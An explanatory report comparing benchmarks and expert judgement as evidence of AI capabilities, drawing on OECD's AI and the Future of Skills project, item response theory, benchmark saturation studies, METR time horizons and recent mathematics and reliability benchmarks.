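# Benchmarks and expert judgement as evidence of what AI can do

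## Two ways of finding out what AI can do

People find out what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do in two main ways. One is direct testing, in which a system attempts tasks and somebody scores the results. The other is expert judgement, in which an informed person estimates, without running a test, whether AI can do a task. Governments, companies and researchers use both, for example when they plan school curricula or decide whether a new model is safe to release.

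The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries known in education for its PISA tests of 15-year-olds, has experimented with both methods since 2016. Its project AI and the Future of Skills tries to measure AI against the skills people use at work, and many of the examples below come from the project's reports.

### One office task, two kinds of answer

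Exams that certify workers include practical tasks. In one example from Mila Staneva's *Overview* (2023), the opening chapter of the project's second volume, an administrative assistant reads a set of e-mails and writes a summary of them. Can AI do this task?

One way to find out what AI can do is to use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might contain 500 sets of office e-mails, each with a list of the points that a good summary has to include. If a system's summaries include every required point for 430 of the 500 sets, it scores 86%. That score applies only to that system, those e-mails and that scoring rule, so an employer still wouldn't know how the system copes with long attachments, or with a thread in which two colleagues settled the important point by phone.

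Asking experts produces a different sort of number, a rating of their confidence that AI can do a task. Margarita Kalamova, in *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* (2023), describes a July 2022 survey in which 12 computer scientists rated 13 job tasks. The survey asked, "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out the task?" The experts could answer 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "Don't know", and the project averaged the percentages. The office tasks, which Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman set out in the same volume, were analysing data on complaints, e-mailing a manager about the results and making a flyer. The same question could be asked about summarising e-mails, which the survey did not include.

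An average rating of 75% measures the experts' confidence that AI can do the task, because the answer scale runs from "No, AI cannot do it" to "Yes, AI can do it". The average is 75% if all twelve experts answer 75%, or if six answer 100% and six answer 50%. In neither case has anyone estimated that AI would get three out of four summaries right, so the rating doesn't mean the same thing as a benchmark score of 75%.

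Another difference is that the experts rated what somebody could build with present methods, while the benchmark score measures a system that already exists. Kalamova explains that the survey instructions let the experts consider any current technique with known capabilities, even one that had only worked in a research setting, and allow for "reasonable advance preparation" to adapt it. They were to think about the finished product and ignore the steps a human would take to get there. An expert could therefore sensibly answer 100% for a task that every product on the market fails, if the only reason is that no company has built one for it.

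### Direct tests

*Project goals, constraints and next steps* (Stuart Elliott, 2023), the closing chapter of the same OECD volume, lists benchmarks, competitions and formal evaluations as examples of direct tests.

ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, shows how benchmarks work. Its builders collected pictures from the web and paid people to check what each one showed, and the resulting labels are the answer key. A developer trains a system on one part of the collection, then tests it on pictures outside the training set. The score is the share that it labels correctly. Someone also had to decide what counted as correct. In the annual ImageNet contest, the main measure gave credit if the right label was among the system's five best guesses. A stricter rule would have given the same systems lower scores.

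Benchmarks for language models are built and run in much the same way. The builders write or collect tasks, decide what counts as a right answer, and run each system under the same conditions. Scoring is easy when a task has a single right answer, or when a program can check the output, as with computer code that has to pass a set of tests. An e-mail summary is harder to score because many different versions could be acceptable. A person or another AI system has to grade it against a sample summary or a rubric (a list of criteria). The builders also have to keep the test questions out of the systems' training data, because otherwise a high score may only reflect memorised answers.

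A good score supports a narrower conclusion about a machine than about a person. Someone who does well on a reading test can probably also read a lease. Staneva points out that this inference does not necessarily hold for AI, which may succeed at one task without having an underlying ability that carries over to others. Révai, Staneva and Baret, in the project's first volume (2021), describe overfitting as a related danger, because developers can often train a computer for a specific task without making it able to do a range of similar ones. Summarising 430 of the 500 sets of e-mails properly would therefore be evidence of broader ability in an office trainee than it was in the system.

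Elliott found that most direct tests also lack human results for comparison, and that the rest often rely on small samples. Exams for human candidates avoid this problem because the candidates' marks already exist. Staneva and colleagues cite a written neurosurgery exam that did not test surgical skill. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 83.4% on it, while the human test takers averaged 73.7%.

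In a competition, several teams' systems attempt the same problem under common rules. Staneva's example is RoboCup, a football tournament for robots. In one of its leagues, every team must use the same model of robot, so differences in play come from the programming. A competition's results depend on who enters, and the strongest group in the field may not have taken part.

Formal evaluations examine more closely why different approaches succeed or fail within one domain. France's national metrology laboratory and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both run them. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021) includes an example of the steps for evaluating weeding robots. For the e-mail task, an evaluator might sort the 70 failed summaries by cause, separating those that left out a deadline from those that mixed up two senders. A benchmark score alone would not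 show that difference, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to use the system.

Staneva calls measures of AI *direct* if they come from standardised tests and *indirect* if they come from experts' second-hand evaluation of test results. Indirect measures include expert surveys, reviews of the research literature, and validations, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's assessments of AI for medical diagnosis. Researchers don't use any of these terms consistently. For the purposes of this report, a validation is effectively a direct test if the system works through real cases and someone scores the outcome.

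In Staneva's scheme, indirect measures ultimately rest on direct ones. This fits a researcher who rates AI's reading ability after years of following reading benchmarks, but it fits less well when nobody has run a test. An expert then has to reason from what the task demands and what existing methods lack. Elliott thinks this kind of judgement is the only information available about tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for current AI.

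### Three jobs for experts

From here on, "expert judgement" means only an expert's estimate of what AI can do, based on knowledge of the field. For example, a computer scientist who has never seen an AI system summarise office mail may estimate that current methods could do it. Such an estimate needs no test, so it can cover tasks for which no test exists.

Experts also choose tests and interpret them. If there are five benchmarks for summarising text, someone has to decide which of them resembles office mail, and whether 86% on it justifies saying that AI can summarise e-mails. Elliott expects this work to remain necessary even where tests are plentiful, because the tests are scattered and differ in quality. For the same reason, the OECD commissioned two AI researchers, Anthony Cohn and José Hernández-Orallo, to develop a way of describing and selecting tests, which they tried out on 36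 tests. Later, according to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a group of 30 specialists helped link benchmark results to human abilities, and 25 researchers reviewed the outcome. All of this is judgement, but it depends on test results.

Expert grading is also part of a direct test, because the system has attempted the task, even though the mark depends on a person's opinion. For example, an experienced office manager reads a summary written by an AI system and marks it against a rubric. Examiners of human workers do much the same. Staneva and colleagues note that licensing exams often end in a plain pass or fail, while certification exams usually grade on a longer scale, which they think suits the evaluation of computers better. Graders can disagree, but they are judging the same piece of work, whereas two experts estimating what AI could do may not even have the same system in mind.

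Expert judgement is an alternative to testing only when experts estimate what AI can do without looking at its work. When a newspaper reports that experts think AI can do part of a job, it is worth finding out whether the experts looked at any of the AI's work.

### Why governments want a comparison with human work

According to Staneva, policy makers need a small set of measures, perhaps five to ten, that non-specialists can follow and that are regularly updated, like inflation or the unemployment rate. Benchmark scores alone don't meet this need. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) argues that such scores are unclear to outsiders, and that even AI researchers cannot tell how they relate to performance in real situations. An education minister who learns that a system scored 86% on e-mail summaries cannot tell from that what to decide about clerical training.

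The minister could use some idea of which human skills AI is catching up with. Elliott separates basic skills such as reading and writing, which schools teach to nearly everyone, from professional skills such as medicine or plumbing, which smaller groups learn later. People also have common skills, such as understanding speech and handling objects, that they mostly pick up without formal teaching. If AI advances faster on common skills, many workers who depend on them may need more schooling. If it advances faster on basic and professional skills, there may be less need for what schools now teach. Elliott expects AI to put large numbers of people out of work only if it progresses quickly on all three kinds of skill.

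Researchers often connect AI with jobs using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by their tasks and activities and the skills, abilities and education they require. The European Union has a counterpart, ESCO. If a measure of AI uses O*NET's categories, a researcher who knows how well AI handles written language can look up which occupations depend on written language.

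Both expert judgement and direct tests can feed into such a comparison. In a 2017 study described by Révai and colleagues, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had AI researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not, using O*NET's task descriptions. Frey and Osborne then worked out how those labels related to nine O*NET variables, such as the originality a job requires, and used the relationship to estimate the probability of automation for some 700 occupations. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans started instead from test results showing AI progress in areas like image and speech recognition. To link that progress to jobs, they too relied on people's opinions, asking gig workers how closely each area related to the abilities listed in O*NET and calculating from the answers how exposed each occupation was.

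O*NET is less useful for this purpose because its task descriptions are so short. Frey and Osborne's experts used one-line descriptions, and Révai and colleagues object that these gave little indication of difficulty. An expert reading a line about summarising correspondence could not tell whether the assistant faces five polite messages or a quarrel spread over two hundred. Révai and colleagues also doubt that any expert has the knowledge of both AI and job design needed to rate a whole job.

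### From ratings to tests, and then to both

The OECD's first attempt, a pilot study in 2016, relied on expert judgement alone. Computer scientists looked at questions from the Survey of Adult Skills, an OECD test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving, and rated whether the technology of the day could answer each one. According to Révai and colleagues, using test questions had two advantages. A test question is far more precise than a job description, so experts need to assume less, and because large numbers of adults had already taken the test, the OECD could place AI on the same scale as people.

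AI and the Future of Skills began in 2019 as an extension of that pilot to the full range of skills used at work. Its planners assumed that experts would know the benchmark results and take them into account, and did not intend to build anything from the results directly. That changed as the work went on. Elliott reports that AI researchers kept objecting that tests for humans pick out differences that matter between people, which may not be the ones that matter for machines. When asked what AI could do, they tended to talk about benchmarks. Rating was also slow, with each set of test questions taking an expert several hours. Elliott estimates that several hundred people worldwide might be recruited to do it. The ratings were sometimes useful and sometimes implausible.

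Direct tests offered much more evidence, with potentially thousands of measures across the subfields of AI. But they followed no common scheme and missed many human skills. By 2023 Elliott had concluded that the project needed both tests and expert judgement, because tests concentrate on what AI systems are currently learning to do and experts have to assess the rest.

The OECD built its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025, on that plan. They cover nine areas of ability, including language, creativity and social interaction, each on a five-level scale. The project team used test results where it could find them and, in the words of the OECD framework, expert judgement "to fill in the gaps". The published ratings describe AI as of November 2024, two years ago. In 2026 the OECD added an exposure measure, which estimates how close AI comes to the abilities each occupation requires.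 Current AI came closest in administrative work and other routine handling of information, which includes the work of the assistant with the e-mails.

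## Why tests exist mainly for tasks near the frontier

Elliott's case for combining tests with expert judgement depends on why tests exist. AI researchers build them mostly to find out whether their own methods are improving, so tests tend to cover the tasks the field is working on at the time. Those tasks are mostly at the frontier, meaning that the best current systems can do them sometimes but not reliably.

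In Elliott's account, a type of task goes through three stages, which the assistant's e-mail summaries can illustrate. As long as no program can make sense of an e-mail thread, nobody builds a benchmark for summarising one, because every system would score zero. Anyone who wants to know how AI does on the task has to ask an expert. Once some programs get some summaries right, researchers build benchmarks to compare them, though experts still have to choose the relevant benchmarks and interpret the combined results. When programs eventually get nearly every summary right, researchers stop producing benchmark results, and expert judgement is again the only source of information.

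That account contains four claims, any of which could be wrong while the others hold:

1. Test results do not exist for levels of performance clearly below or clearly above what current AI can do.
2. Experts can easily judge tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for AI, and they mostly agree about them.
3. Experts disagree about tasks under active research, because their estimates depend on how much of the latest work they happen to have seen.
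4. Even where tests are plentiful, their results rarely stand on their own without expert judgement.

Elliott expects agreement to be easy at the extremes, but in 2023 the project had little evidence on whether it was. Most of the ratings it had collected were for school and adult-skills questions, on which experts placed AI somewhere in the middle of the human range. The OECD's later five-level scales follow the predicted pattern. The bottom levels describe solved problems, the middle levels often have standard benchmarks, and the higher levels rest on experts' estimates. But the OECD defined the lowest level as solved problems, so the scales illustrate the argument more than they confirm it.

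People who build tests provide better support for the claim about missing tests. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures how well AI systems handle software work, wrote in a January note that it mainly builds tasks that existing models can't do but that models could manage in a year or two, and that most other benchmark builders do the same.

### How much a test question reveals

Researchers' interests explain part of this pattern. There is also a statistical reason, and it would apply even to researchers who loved easy questions.

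Exam designers use a set of methods called item response theory, which places the ability of a test taker and the difficulty of a question on one common scale. As *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains, many versions of it make the probability of a correct answer depend on the gap between the two. A common version is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

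Here P is the probability that a system answers the question correctly, exp is the exponential function, θ (theta) is the system's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. If θ equals b, the system has an even chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

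Nobody can observe θ directly, so testers estimate it from the answers. The information that one question adds to the estimate is a²P(1−P). *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is largest, at a²/4, when θ equals b. This is because a tester learns almost nothing from watching a system pass a question it was almost certain to pass, or fail one it had no chance of passing.

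The standard error of the estimate (roughly, how far off it is likely to be) is 1 divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. On a test of 100 equally difficult questions with a = 1, a system whose ability matches their difficulty has P = 0.5. Each question contributes 0.25, so the total is 25 and the standard error is 1/5, or 0.20. The table repeats the calculation for systems that are too good for the test.

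| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | Expected score out of 100 | Standard error of θ | Questions needed to get back to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 3 | 95 | 0.47 | about 550 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 1.23 | about 3,760 |

The standard errors are the same for systems that are 3 or 5 points too weak, but their expected scores are 5 and 0.7.

Suppose two systems differ by one point of ability. If the weaker one is level with the questions, the expected scores are 50 and 73 out of 100, and the difference is easy to see. If the weaker one is already 5 points above the questions, the expected scores are 99.3 and 99.8, so both will usually get 99 or 100. Even the standard error of 1.23 understates the uncertainty here. A system 5 points above the questions has about an even chance of answering all 100 correctly, and if it does, the best-fitting value of θ is infinite, so the test shows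 only that the system's ability is somewhere above the level of the questions.

Setting a = 1 keeps the sums simple, but real questions vary in discrimination. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Higher discrimination makes a question more informative only when ability is close to the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, a question with a = 2 carries four times as much information as one with a = 1, but when they are 3 points apart, it carries less than a quarter as much. A benchmark full of high-discrimination questions therefore becomes uninformative sooner than the table suggests.

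Hofmann and colleagues show the effect on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. As a simulated language model steadily improved during training, its most informative questions shifted from very easy to very hard. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that the standard estimate of information falls to nearly zero for many benchmark questions, and that this is worst for the weakest and strongest models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped every question on which all their models got the same result. On several of the benchmarks, about ten questions chosen to suit each model were enough to recover its score on the full benchmark.

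This affects METR's *time horizon*, a measurement that many people follow. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR estimates it with the same formula, using the logarithm of the expert's time in place of b. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR (2026), the upper limit of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

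The improvement didn't last. In February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. METR added much longer tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title continues that they "are getting harder to measure".

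### Ranking systems and certifying them

All of this concerns the estimate of θ, which matters to someone comparing two systems. But an office manager who already has a system and wants it to summarize the e-mails needs to know how often it will get a summary wrong.

A saturated test, one on which the top systems all score too high to be told apart, can still put an upper limit on a system's failure rate. Suppose a manager has a system summarise 100 independent sets of e-mails and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 3%, the chance of this would be 0.97^100, or a little under 5%. The manager can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. With 500 sets and no failures, the limit drops to about 0.6%.

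The quantity P(1−P) also affects how precisely a test measures the pass rate, but here a smaller value means more precision. The standard error of the pass rate on 100 questions is the square root of P(1−P)/100, which is 5 percentage points for a system that passes half of them and only 0.8 points for one that passes 99.3%. The 100 questions therefore measure the stronger system's pass rate fairly precisely, even though they could hardly place it on a scale of ability.

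Certifying a system takes more trials as the standard rises. At 95% confidence, one failure in the 100 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3% to about 4.7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. METR's January note gives a similar number from practice, about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a time horizon at 99% reliability. The share of tasks that are broken or wrongly marked would have to be far below 1%, because otherwise even a perfect system might score at most 98% and appear to have no 99% horizon.

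The trials also have to be independent, and repeated attempts at the same task may not be. METR reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, built this kind of correlation into their statistical reanalysis of METR's data. If the office manager runs 20 sets of e-mails five times each and the system does the same thing every time, that amounts to 20 independent trials rather than 100, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

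The trials also help little if they leave out the kind of e-mail that causes trouble. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as having "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, so a system can be very good on average and still be hard to rely on. Small changes in phrasing or formatting can make it fail. Users in law, medicine and finance care most about rare but serious mistakes, and METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

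This weakens the last stage of Elliott's account. Researchers drop a solved benchmark because it no longer ranks their systems, which makes sense for research but is a poor reason for employers to do without it. Expert judgement is a weak replacement. A computer scientist who is certain that AI can summarise e-mails may not know whether it fails once in 50 times or once in 5,000, and the failure rate is most of what matters to an office that handles 40 threads a day.

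### Do people and AI find the same things hard?

Elliott's three stages need only a scale of how difficult tasks are for AI. But the OECD wants to compare AI with people, and an expert with no test results may well judge a task by how hard it looks for a person. It would therefore help if the tasks that are harder for people were also harder for AI.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox and that it reflects which problems researchers find interesting. The paradox, from a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the popular view that what people find hard is easy for computers, and vice versa. In chess, the usual example, choosing the moves turned out to be easier for a machine than picking up the pieces. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, Narayanan argues that researchers pay little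 attention to tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. They also tend to leave alone tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are mostly easy for one and hard for the other, so the two difficulties seem opposed.

Narayanan's point fits with Elliott's. If researchers test only a selected range of tasks, patterns within that range may not hold for tasks in general. This caution also applies to the studies below, since each uses questions that someone thought worth asking.

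Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used results from thousands of language models to work out how hard the questions in six datasets were for AI. They compared this with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They used rank correlations, where 1 means two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Most correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics dataset, but the correlation for answer length was −0.28 in a dataset of harder multiple-choice questions. The number of reasoning steps correlated with AI difficulty at 0.49 in one mathematics dataset and at −0.08 in another.

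Some of those measures are crude, though, since a long answer isn't necessarily a hard one for a person. Studies that had people do the tasks find more overlap between what is hard for people and what is hard for models. *HUME* (2025) compared human and model performance on 19 combinations of task and language and found a rank correlation of 0.52. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong, and the researchers who looked through those puzzles couldn't find a single cause for these exceptions.

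Time horizons depend more heavily on a shared scale, because they measure difficulty by how long tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian tested this measure with 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. Overall, tasks that took people longer were harder for AI, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time made almost no difference to difficulty. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

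The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts. In a reanalysis posted in late November, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changes the rate at which they double.

The shared scale doesn't hold across different kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, and it estimates Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A single scale can also fit badly when only models are being compared. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis of their eight safety benchmarks, one underlying ability accounted for only 47% of the variation between models, while three accounted for 77%.

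How hard tasks are for people can give an expert some guidance when comparing similar tasks, such as two word puzzles or two programming jobs. But it is a poor basis for concluding that an AI that can pass a law exam must also be able to handle an office's mail.

### Tests that nobody can afford to grade

Whether a task has a test depends on how easily its results can be scored, as well as on its difficulty. The OECD found that language and vision have had benchmarks for decades, while social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments. Chatbots hold conversations and write stories every day with mixed results, so these abilities should be at the stage where tests are plentiful, but there is no inexpensive way to score them. The OECD planned a first workshop in 2026 on new tests for the levels that have none, with development to begin in 2027.

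METR's tasks show how much the need for a score limits what a benchmark can include. Each task is self-contained, has clear instructions and comes with a program that checks whether the attempt succeeded. METR acknowledges that most jobs are not like this, because they involve other people and results that no program can score. For instance, none of the tasks behind its January figures involved going back and forth with a human, though much office work does.

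Comparing AI with people is also expensive. METR pays software engineers to make timed attempts at its tasks, usually about four per task. Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks these attempts gave no usable time, so METR relied on an expert's estimate instead. In its January note, METR calls both building the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive". A task that takes an engineer two weeks might be at the frontier and still go untested, because somebody would have to pay several engineers for two weeks each.

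The gaps probably make AI look better than it is. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. This works best where a program can check the answer, so the tasks that are easiest to test are often the ones that models have trained on most. METR found that AI agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

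Researchers can test work that has no automatic score if they are willing to use experts' time to grade it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests in METR's November update. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are relevant to AI research and neither is obviously beyond what current AI can attempt, but marking them took a lot of work.

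### Tasks that look easy

Elliott expects experts to agree about tasks that are far too easy for current AI. They may well agree, but they could still be wrong. "Easy" could also mean either that people find a task easy or that some AI system has already mastered it.

How easy people find a task is sometimes a bad guide to whether AI can do it. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested models on French trivia questions marked as beginner, confirmed or expert level. As expected, the models' average accuracy fell from 60% on beginner questions to 48% on expert ones. But on the topics they knew least about, they scored close to random guessing at every level, even beginner. The accuracy of the five French speakers who answered the same questions declined gradually as the level rose. John (2026), in *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*, reports that Harvard researchers found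 AI systems struggled when they had to weigh many interacting factors at once, even in tasks that are relatively simple for people.

A record of success is better evidence, but it may come from a different system than the one being judged. The OECD's scales rate the state of the art across all of AI, including specialised programs and robots. The OECD warns that any particular system may lack some of the abilities at its level, and that abilities which work in narrow applications may be hard to build into a general system. An expert who says that AI solved a task years ago may mean a program built only for that task, not a general chatbot like the one the office has bought.

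Experts can be wrong about hard tasks too. Narayanan recalls that people cited computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012 and 2013. Narayanan thinks the same could happen in robotics, and that it is false comfort to count on robots staying clumsy.

A mistake about whether AI can do a task is quicker to catch when the task is easy than when it is impossible for current systems. If no system can attempt a task, they will all score zero on a test, and expert judgement is about the only evidence available. An easy task can be given to a system straight away, and if it really is easy, marking the result shouldn't take long. Elliott's argument explains why researchers don't bother to test easy tasks, but an employer who is about to rely on a system for one has every reason to.

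## Records of benchmarks: when they expire and which jobs they reach

If researchers stop testing a task once AI has mastered it, as Elliott argues, then old benchmarks should stop separating the best systems, new ones should be harder, and large parts of ordinary work should have no benchmark at all. Several groups have looked for these patterns by collecting dozens or hundreds of benchmarks and recording how close together the top scores are, or which jobs the tasks resemble.

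### Counting worn-out benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks for language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Earlier work, including a 2022 study by Ott and colleagues, had described scores levelling off but gave no numerical rule for deciding when a benchmark was finished. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score anyone can expect. If the scores are close together but low, they call the benchmark stagnated, because it may still distinguish between better models later.

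Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the standard error of that gap:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

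That count is rough because it depends on the formula for the standard error. The usual formula would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by the square root of n because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. If the best model scores 92% on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 89%, their index is 0.59, which is moderate. Dividing by n would make it practically zero. When they divided by n on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many have expired.

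Akhtar and colleagues also found that benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. The formula accounts for some of this difference. If the benchmark in the example had 100 questions instead of 10,000, the same two scores would give an index of 0.95.

Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Age was still one of the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping test questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks kept theirs secret, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

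Models can saturate a benchmark without mastering the task it tests. Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems with 40 of the 60 benchmarks, such as wrong answers in the key or test questions that had leaked into training data. If five models all score 95% partly because they have seen the questions, researchers can no longer use the benchmark to rank them and have learned little about whether they can do the work. In Elliott's account, experts take over judging what AI can do when tests run out. Those experts may wrongly believe that AI has solved a task because models have saturated its benchmark.

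### Fourteen months of FrontierMath Tier 4

The research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025 as the hardest part of FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark. Professional mathematicians wrote the 50 problems, which could take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch published two of them as samples and tested models on the other 48. The best score at launch was about 5%, or two or three problems. Later in 2025, GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by solving six problems, one more than its nearest rival, but Epoch noted that this lead was not statistically significant.

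In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the new model "saturates" FrontierMath Tier 4 with a score of 98%. 李 (2026) gave the more exact figure of 97.6% in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. About a week later, Astra solved the last problem in the tier that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

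The problems had changed in the meantime. In May 2026 a note on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a project that OpenAI supports, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. In June Epoch released a corrected version, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. The new Tier 4 has 43 problems. (A score of 97.6% would fit 40 right answers out of 41, if Epoch still sets two problems aside as samples.)

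So the 5% and the 97.6% are scores on different sets of problems. Models still improved enormously, but the errors could have misled anyone watching the scores in between. If a third of the answers in a key are wrong, a flawless mathematician scores about 67%. Several excellent models might have clustered just below that score, making it look as if AI had reached its limit.

Whether a model has saturated a benchmark can also depend on the software around it. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and said that it had saturated this benchmark too. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% on its semi-private games with its standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes that it selects (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Experts who had read only one of these announcements would have very different ideas of what the model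 can do, depending on which one they had read.

Epoch already has a harder test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, and the other four systems scored zero.

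As Elliott's account predicts, soon after one test stopped being useful, researchers had another on which most systems fail completely. The new test also exposes a weakness in the saturation index. Scores of 3% and 0% on 68 problems give an index of about 0.78, which counts as high saturation, because such a small gap could easily be noise. Akhtar and colleagues would call that benchmark stagnated, and they acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low. Their total of 29 may therefore include some tests that models have barely begun to solve.

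### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Tier 4 measured the hardest thing a model could do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

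The Google researchers began with seed questions, each aimed at one simple ability. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The seed also had to be easy to explain, and a failure had to look absurd. Of the 321 seeds that met every requirement, 136 went into the benchmark, each as the basis of a family of four closely related questions.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on families of question variants. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and succeeded on every family when given four tries. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries. The best score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest model scored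 80 percentage points lower when it had to succeed every time than when it had to succeed only once in four tries.

Part of the fall from about 97% to 86% is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score is closer to what users care about, though it doesn't reveal a separate weakness. A clerk who does 40 counts a day and gets 3% of them wrong will make a mistake on most days.

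Most experts would presumably say that AI can count coffee mugs, and the results with four tries would support them. But as with the e-mail summaries, an expert who is right about that may still not know how often a system fails.

Kelly and colleagues' test fits Elliott's account quite well. The questions are easy for people but at the frontier for models, because the researchers chose ones that models answered correctly only some of the time. This filter removed tasks on which no model ever fails, so those remain untested, and nobody can use the scores to estimate how often AI fails at easy tasks in general. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google is still looking for failures, offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that the leading models get wrong.

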